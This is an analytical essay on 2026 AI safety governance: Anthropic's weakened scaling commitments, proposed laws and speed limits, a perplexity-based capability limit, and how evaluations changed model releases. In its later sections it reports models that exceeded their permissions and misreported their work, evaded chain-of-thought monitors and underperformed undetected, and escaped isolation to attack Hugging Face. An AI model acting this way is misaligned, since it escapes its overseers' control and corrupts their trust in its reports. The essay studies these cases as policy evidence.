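Critics' main real-world example is the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz traces how the company's promise to pause loosened, and writes that over the policy's history the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". The 2023 version committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. The second version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, but that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Under the third, Mowshowitz writes, Anthropic is willing to cross a threshold first unless other developers have explicitly committed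 to hold back.

The critics are angry partly because people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a binding commitment. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, had scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear, and predicted a substantial chance that those conditions would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and the probability it gave had fallen to about zero by April 2026. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalls employees saying in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When that stopped being true, he says, they pointed to the scaling policy instead, and "that too has caved".

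This complicates Amodei's account of recruitment. If people joined Anthropic or stopped criticising it because of a promise, the company benefited before it had to keep the promise, and then withdrew it. Habryka still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held responsible for having made it.

The criticism reached a much wider public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, organised the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control and concentrate power, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied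 for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". A preamble explains that they singled out Anthropic, though its rivals are in the same race, because it alone presents itself as a safety company and trades on that reputation.

At least 80 people had signed the petition over Anthropic's IPO when The National published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Within a week more than 1,000 had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of extinction. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who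 wants AI built as fast as possible. People with such different aims are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Some, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, also have businesses to promote.

The Center for AI Safety backed the statement with specific allegations, which are listed in Constantin (2026), *'Not a safe AI company'*. One is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but pitches it to investors as an advantage. Its share prospectus does describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Another is that Anthropic "quietly" dropped its pause commitment in February. It did drop the commitment, but "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic announced and explained the change, and Mowshowitz thanked it for doing so. The third is that Anthropic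 lobbied to weaken AI safety bills in California and New York.

All three concern how the company behaves. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) pointed out that the signatories tested no models, and they offer no evidence that Anthropic's safeguards are worse than other companies'. Anthropic has also resisted pressure at least once. The National noted that it was still fighting the White House in court over a demand to remove some restrictions on the Defence Department's use of its models.

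### Learning or erosion?

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments and argued for replacing them, says they were a mistake from the start. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks nobody yet knows enough to choose binding rules wisely, so a company that adopts them will sometimes adopt the wrong ones. His colleague Sam Bowman says Anthropic misjudged how governments and other developers would behave by 2026. Bowman thinks the new commitments still matter because outside parties will help verify what the company reports about risks and safeguards.

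A company can have good reasons to revise its safety thresholds. The people who wrote the first ones were guessing about models that didn't exist, and Anthropic's biology tests turned out too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed one. A company that kept a bad rule just to look consistent would waste effort on the wrong danger. But a company yielding to commercial pressure would offer the same reasons, so they can't show by themselves why it changed its rules.

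An ambiguous laboratory trial is a reason for a company to redraw a threshold, because it bears on how dangerous the model is. Slow governments and determined rivals make a pause more expensive or less useful, but they don't change how dangerous the model is. Anthropic gave both kinds of reason in February, and its decision to stop promising a unilateral pause rests mostly on what governments and rivals were doing.

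The direction of changes to the thresholds also matters. If early thresholds were honest guesses, some were probably too lax, and a developer that is learning will tighten those while loosening others. A long run of changes that all make release easier would be hard to explain as correcting random mistakes.

The timing of a revision also matters. A developer has much more to gain from revising a threshold in launch week than from doing so long before any model gets near it. Anthropic published the third version of its policy the same month it first had a Mythos-class model, which looks bad, though its later decision to hold that model back counts in its favour.

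Mowshowitz doubts that the new policy can still stop Anthropic from doing something it wants to do, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period at real cost. The training delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November is the closest it has come to such a pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted the time partly to make its weights harder to steal. By Mowshowitz's account, Karnofsky had earlier argued that the risk of theft alone shouldn't slow the company down. The blogger at Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, but accepts that the schedule changed, because the company had disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. However, Anthropic chose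 to delay without any threshold in its policy requiring it.

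## The view that governments must set the limits, and the case against it

Anthropic chose to delay its training run and can resume it whenever it likes, and its rivals don't have to wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) noted that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Some people therefore think a costly safety threshold will last only if it binds every frontier developer, which no company can arrange alone.

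In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, waiting a month for better safeguards costs Alder $100 million. If $80 million of that is business lost to Birch, a law that makes both companies wait would reduce Alder's cost to about $20 million, because most of those customers would buy a month later. Alder's managers would also no longer have to guess what Birch will do.

Common thresholds would also be easier to check. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that companies' published thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or to verify that a model has crossed one. They warn that without common minimums, developers may compete by lowering their safety standards.

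Many people at these companies want government help. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others asked the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Clark, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, as well as chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

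### From disclosure to the power to block

Amodei came to this position in stages. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he explains why he had wanted only modest laws a few years earlier. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, in the hope that later lawmakers would learn from the disclosures what to target.

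By June he thought the dangers were clear enough, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown what a frontier model could do in cybersecurity. He proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft, which must pass technical tests. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release if the results showed unacceptable risk.

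*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that in September Amodei called for slower progress and suggested a "speed limit" on self-improving AI as a subject for global talks. On 30 November he included the speed limit in a proposed American law.

| Date | What Amodei wanted the law to require | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Developers disclose safety procedures, tests and serious incidents | No models |
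| June 2026 | Third parties test powerful models for four risks | Release |
| November 2026 | Developers also assess risks before training and internal use, admit embedded evaluators, and wait before using a new model to build the next | Training, internal use and release |

The November outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the speed limit, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. To control that pace, Amodei prefers blocking individual models to capping the computing power a developer may use. An agency would set capability thresholds and matching safety standards. It could then block a model that exceeded a threshold without meeting the standard, even if the model posed no imminent danger. He suggests CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, for this role, but proposes no thresholds, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes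 para frenar la IA de frontera* observed.

Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. But he opposes stopping AI development altogether, for the same reasons he gives for taking part in it and because he believes AI can be built safely.

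The biggest change since June is that a regulator could act before a model reaches any customer. An aviation regulator can mostly wait until somebody wants to carry passengers, but a frontier model can help build a more capable one before anybody outside the company has used it.

### A wait before a model builds its successor

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to develop better AI models. In its full form, a model would build its successor without human involvement. Amodei says today's models can't do this but may be able to soon. By September 2026, Claude could lead about 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development tasks under human supervision, up from almost none in February, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. If each model speeds up work on the next, the result is a reinforcing loop.

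Amodei's speed limit would bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, though they could use it for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait. He compares the limit to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away, and says the wait would give people time to study each model before using it to help build another.

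The wait limits how often the loop can repeat. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait between models allows about four a year, and a 60-day wait about six, even if building them takes no time.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 successive models a year and so would slow development only if it were much faster than today. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He describes the wait as an experiment and admits that it is far shorter than the one he wants from Congress. His own argument gives reason to expect this gap, since a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind its competitors unless they waited too.

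A compulsory wait has two weaknesses. It limits the number of steps but not their size, so a developer could take bigger ones. It also applies only to a "significantly more capable" model, and a developer might release a series of small improvements, none of which qualified. The law would need an agreed way to measure capability.

### A shared limit based on prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, eight days before Amodei's essay. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower score is better.

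Suppose the test text is two tokens long, and a model gave the first correct token a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.125. Multiplying these gives 0.0625, and the square root (because there are two tokens) is 0.25. Perplexity is 1 divided by 0.25, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would have a perplexity of 2.5.

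OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, the two models in the example score about 1.39 and 0.92. On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models that scored below 0.8 were far better at cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects similarly important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be.

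Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One advance he would consider sufficient is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not say who would verify that a developer had reached the milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

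Unlike most capability thresholds, Pachocki's limit would depend on general ability rather than a particular danger, because nobody knows which dangers come next. His plan also relies on agreement among developers, as does the broader plan that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published hours after Amodei's essay. According to Diario TI, that broader plan gives government no specific role. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. But an agreement that no law enforces is open to the same problem Alder and Birch had, because each developer gains by crossing the limit while the others hold back.

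### Does perplexity track danger?

Perplexity has advantages over ordinary benchmarks and computing power. Models soon get nearly everything right on an ordinary benchmark, which then can't distinguish between them, whereas OpenAI has used perplexity since its early models. A limit on computing power misses improvements that let a developer do more with the same chips. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reported that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity to compute for that reason.

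Its worst defect is that it covers only pretraining. Later training, and extra time to reason before answering, can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop a little below GPT-4's score, they might still have been free to build the far more capable GPT-5.2.

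Comparing companies' models is also difficult. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, while another treats the word as a single token and gives it 0.25. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second 4. Measuring per character would fix this, but it wouldn't correct for differences in training data, which make some models better at predicting code and others better at predicting novels. OpenAI's test text is its own private code, so rivals can't score their models on it unless OpenAI shares it.

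The scale may also mean something different as models improve. Some text is impossible to predict, so perplexity has an unknown minimum, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to produce larger increases in ability as models approach it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the recent steep fall in OpenAI's scores is partly an artefact of how the company measured them. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

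A perplexity score also can't show whether a model refuses dangerous requests or behaves well unsupervised, so it would work better as a trigger for further testing than as a judgment of safety. If a new model predicted text much better than any before it, an agency could require thorough dangerous-capability evaluations before the developer used it, and again after any large improvement from later training.

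### Who would write the rules?

The companies with the most to lose from regulation are helping to design it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, thinks regulating frontier developers, which have large legal teams, would let them write the rules and shut everyone else out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) also alleges that the evaluators Amodei wants to put inside his competitors come from a safety movement that Anthropic and its backers helped to fund.

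Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, licensed private organisations would judge whether the biggest developers' safety frameworks were adequate. Even honest assessors could delay developers if there were too few of them. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compares them to bridge inspectors in a city where only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months. A company with six months of cash could not wait that long, though Alder could.

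Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. The FRONTIER Act fits that description, since it requires licensed assessors only for developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. The bill also covers assessors' conflicts of interest and requires a yearly study of whether there are enough assessors.

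His reply is harder to reconcile with another complaint that Hot Air reprinted. According to the complaint, sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations. Today's frontier models use about 100 times as many, and the laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. If the complaint is accurate, Anthropic's draft would cover companies well behind the frontier.

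Other critics think Anthropic wants too little regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, regardless of what Amodei writes. Diario TI also noted that an Anthropic draft bill reported in October would have overridden state laws, whereas Amodei wrote in his essay a month later that states should be free to strengthen them. Both complaints could be true, because a rule could be easy for Anthropic to satisfy and still be expensive for a small rival. This is the usual worry about letting an industry draft its own regulations.

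Opponents also question Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, told the company in June that "you want the government to save us from... you". According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, called Anthropic's talk of a slowdown rhetoric that required no sacrifice, because the company didn't plan to slow down. The training delay has since required some sacrifice from Anthropic. But Karpf, who agrees that regulation should restrain the race, asks why the companies in it should be allowed to police themselves.

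### What if the regulator is wrong?

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes for pages about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who could switch it off. This is a practical worry for Anthropic, given its court fight with the White House over military use of its models. An administration that could block a model might use that power to punish a company that had refused its demands.

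In June, Amodei proposed limiting the blocking power to the four named risks and called for protection against political favouritism. In November he added that regulators would have to follow a defined administrative process. These protections would help, but an appeal takes time. If American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a company could fall behind its competitors during an appeal, even if it won.

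A regulator can also be too lenient. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how a law could specify one that a reluctant developer, such as xAI or Meta, couldn't easily game. He writes that developers already test their models, and that the hard part is making a bad result have consequences.

Written rules also become outdated quickly. European rules set the 10²⁵ threshold when far fewer models reached it. Amodei would let an agency set and revise the numbers, but more freedom to revise its rules would also give the agency more opportunities to make mistakes or do favours. Congress would have to balance that risk against the risk of outdated rules.

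Some people see no emergency that would justify such risks. The computer scientist Mark Riedl says the big companies are on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa expects AI simply to keep progressing, perhaps faster, according to Scientific American. If they are right, a compulsory wait would delay useful products for little benefit.

Rival chief executives had endorsed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but Trump criticised it within days, Reporter.gr noted. Trump's administration favours light regulation, though it has since signed a voluntary accord with leading developers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as a chance to address core concerns without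 sacrificing innovation.

### Would China slow down too?

An American law would bind American companies, and Hot Air argues that Chinese developers would use the delay to catch up. Chinese developers released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and one of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of model performance. Two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions posted a plan for reaching recursive self-improvement.

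Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it can protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and China's remote use of foreign data centres. thezvi agrees, and believes the lead is larger than Amodei thinks.

Amodei himself estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each compulsory 90-day wait delayed the frontier by its full length, two waits would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a year. The real delay would probably be shorter, because other research would continue during each wait. Still, the lead would allow only a few waits unless chip controls slowed Chinese developers by a similar amount, and Hot Air says those controls are weakening as developers find alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

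A longer slowdown would therefore need China's cooperation, which Amodei proposed in September alongside the export controls. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to that essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". But China's AI safety framework also includes a warning about recursive self-improvement, so the two governments have at least one shared danger to discuss.

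## Do evaluation results change what is released?

Developers generally act on bad evaluations, usually by releasing the model with more protection and very rarely by dropping it. A law that let an agency block a model after a bad evaluation would therefore make less difference than if developers ignored the results.

An evaluation result changes a release only if a different result would have led to a different decision. Nobody can rerun a launch with a different score, so outsiders rely on weaker evidence: whether the developer had said beforehand what it would do, whether its response was expensive, and whether anyone outside the company saw the result. Seven decisions from May 2025 to November 2026 can be compared on these points.

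| Model | What the developer found | Standard it applied | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Might help novices make biological weapons | Anthropic's ASL-3 | Released it with stricter safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Might help novices cause severe biological harm | OpenAI's High level, biology | Released it with stricter safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Might help attackers scale up cyberattacks | OpenAI's High level, cybersecurity | Released it with stricter safeguards |
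| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very good at finding security flaws | Anthropic's judgement of the cyber risk | Gave it to about 50 partners |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws by itself | OpenAI's Critical level, cybersecurity | Delayed it, then released it with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeded its permissions and misreported its work | OpenAI's internal bar for behaviour | Withheld it |
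| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No result given | A higher internal standard for security and alignment | Postponed its training |

For every one of these decisions, the developer is the main source both for what it found and for why it acted.

### When a developer can't rule a danger out

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under its ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that testers had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that someone could try to make a more dangerous version of the flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for them, although it hadn't shown that the model had.

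Under the "cannot rule out" standard, a developer treats a threshold as crossed until the evidence shows otherwise. Alder's committee used it when the laboratory trial was inconclusive. OpenAI used it in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

The standard makes sense because it is much harder to show that a danger is absent than that it is present. If a developer waited for proof of danger, that proof might come from an accident. The standard also leads to safeguards that anyone can try to get past, such as a new classifier, and outside specialists do try. The company mostly keeps the tests that prompted those safeguards internal. Anthropic later called the cost of ASL-3 reasonable.

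But a rating given on this basis becomes less informative over time. If a developer's tests can't rule out a danger for one model, they are unlikely to rule it out for a more capable successor, so later models get the same rating. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, an everyday assistant that costs a quarter as much to use. OpenAI rated both Critical in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The rating had been new eleven weeks earlier, and OpenAI had delayed a launch to prepare for it, but by November most of the safeguards were ready. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to rate High for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up the development of new AI), and OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

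The standard also works only if the developer applies it at the next level up. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for that level, ASL-4, for Opus 4. Obsolete objected that the company hadn't published the detailed warning-sign tests it once promised for ASL-4.

### GPT-6 Astra: from a suspicion to a finding

GPT-6 Astra is unusual because further testing confirmed a precautionary judgement. In August 2026 OpenAI said that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it had.

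A model is Critical under OpenAI's framework if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Specialists then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defences of both. This is much better evidence than OpenAI or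 Anthropic had for the earlier precautionary ratings, because a working attack leaves little doubt that the model is capable of it.

Because a Critical model needs safeguards before any release, the rating also affected work inside OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, a period of restricted use before more staff got access, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet the new rules. When it released the model on 3 September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

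The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that the monitoring takes 20 percent extra computing power, which is needed for as long as people use the model. It is hard to say how much of Astra's delay the rating caused, because OpenAI was also dealing with the attack on Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the delay as part of a general review of the company's safety practices.

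OpenAI alone made the separate judgement that the safeguards were good enough, saying it believed they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It had acted on the mere possibility of danger, but it relied on its own confidence in the safeguards. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried eight jailbreaks would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the model (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, and classifiers and account monitoring would catch some of those that got through.

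OpenAI released Astra despite an unfavourable result on monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that chain-of-thought monitoring worked less well on Astra, which was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI noted that it had mostly seen this under instruction and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and it promised to keep investigating. Unlike the cybersecurity result, the monitoring result apparently had no threshold or required safeguards attached to it.

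### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, saying the model's cybersecurity abilities made it too dangerous. It instead gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

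Six months later, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei listed the wait before general release among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

Outsiders can confirm the dates of the restricted and general releases, but not how much of its lead Anthropic lost by waiting. Only Anthropic knows exactly what it had in February, when it first had a model of this class, and rivals may have had unreleased models too. Anthropic also gives up less with a limited release than with no release, because the partners may pay and it can keep using the model itself.

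Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* raised two less flattering explanations: that "most dangerous" had become a way of advertising "most powerful", and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone. Later events count somewhat against the computing explanation. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had similar capabilities, and also made Mythos 5, a version without the strict biological and cyber filters, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. The American government restricted Fable 5 within days. If computing power had been the only constraint, Anthropic would not have needed two versions with different filters. A shortage could still have affected the timing, and the advertising explanation could be true even if the danger was real.

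The protection was temporary in any case. By October Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Holding back a model gives defenders some months to prepare, and the benefit depends on how many flaws they fix in that time.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, drawing partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

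The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. But in internal tests it used outside tools and services without asking permission, and it wasn't always honest with testers about what it had done, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Journal did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

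These tests measured propensity, or how often the model would take unauthorised actions. They didn't measure whether it was capable of serious harm, because its predecessor already was. OpenAI hasn't said what score would have been good enough, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

This is still the clearest case of an evaluation changing a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra but called it off after the tests went badly, giving up a model it wanted to release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had improved on "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. An agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it is also more likely to bypass a restriction that somebody set on purpose. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance between persistence and respect for such restrictions.

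A model that ignores its instructions and misdescribes its work is also a bad product, and a bank would not want it even if the bank cared nothing about AI safety. OpenAI's decision to shelve its model is therefore limited evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers loved. Anthropic was closer to that position with Mythos.

OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reported that the company had just paused training of its most advanced models after agents exceeded their instructions and entered government websites. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week, and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside checks. Competition gave OpenAI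 a reason to release the model, because Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. Under less pressure, OpenAI might have responded to the same test results by releasing the model with extra monitoring.

The cancellation turned out to be a moderate setback for OpenAI. The company kept the underlying model, planned to find out what had gone wrong, and trained the model further. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The original launch was due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra.

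### Did an evaluation delay Anthropic's next model?

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027 is harder to connect to any test. The company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that the postponement was not a response to a safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had happened.

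If evaluation results caused the delay, they must have come from earlier models or from tests of Anthropic's own defences, because the next model did not exist yet.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is the most obvious candidate for an evaluation that influenced the company's decision to delay training its latest model. METR estimated that on well-specified tasks the pace had roughly doubled in a year, and thought that much of the increase came from AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But METR published the study on 5 November, after Anthropic had first disclosed the delay in a share prospectus dated 26 October, according to Tech Trenches. METR's researchers had been at the company since August, so managers may have known roughly what the study would find, but nobody has said that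 this influenced them.

Security testing is a more likely influence. Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Amodei considered this typical of what AI was now uncovering across the industry. If models can find flaws at that rate, thieves can use them to do the same, and the weights of a more capable model are worth more to steal. Anthropic may therefore have concluded from testing models such as Mythos that its existing security was inadequate for the next one, though this is an inference from the timing and the stated aims.

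Restraint of this kind has an advantage over waiting for a bad result, because by the time a dangerous-capability evaluation shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the weights exist and somebody could steal them. But outsiders have almost nothing to check, because the restraint isn't tied to a result or a threshold.

A commenter raised that doubt at once when StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The commenter asked whether the announcement was "safety-washing" and suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower.

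The prospectus makes it unlikely that the essay's account was entirely invented. According to Tech Trenches, though, the prospectus cited only protection against theft as the reason. The essay, published a month later, also cited alignment. Alignment may have been a reason from the start, or Anthropic may have already decided to take the time and only later decided to use it for alignment.

It is easier to believe that the delay sets Anthropic back. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. They came mainly from the teams that make models more capable. If American developers are three months apart, a six-week delay uses up half of a lead. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied in January. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose on the day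 of the announcement.

### From an attack on Hugging Face to a withheld model

Events at OpenAI between May and November 2026 formed a feedback loop, and outsiders can trace almost all of it. The loop began in May and June, when OpenAI was training several research models for its own use and tested their ability to carry out cyberattacks in environments it meant to keep isolated.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team at OpenAI saw in late May that models were reaching the open internet, and that the evaluation continued after a further alert in June. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. In July, a large group of agents got out during a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier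 response.

After the attack, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It paused some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. It also began to rewrite its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to the attack and to the discovery that Astra might be Critical.

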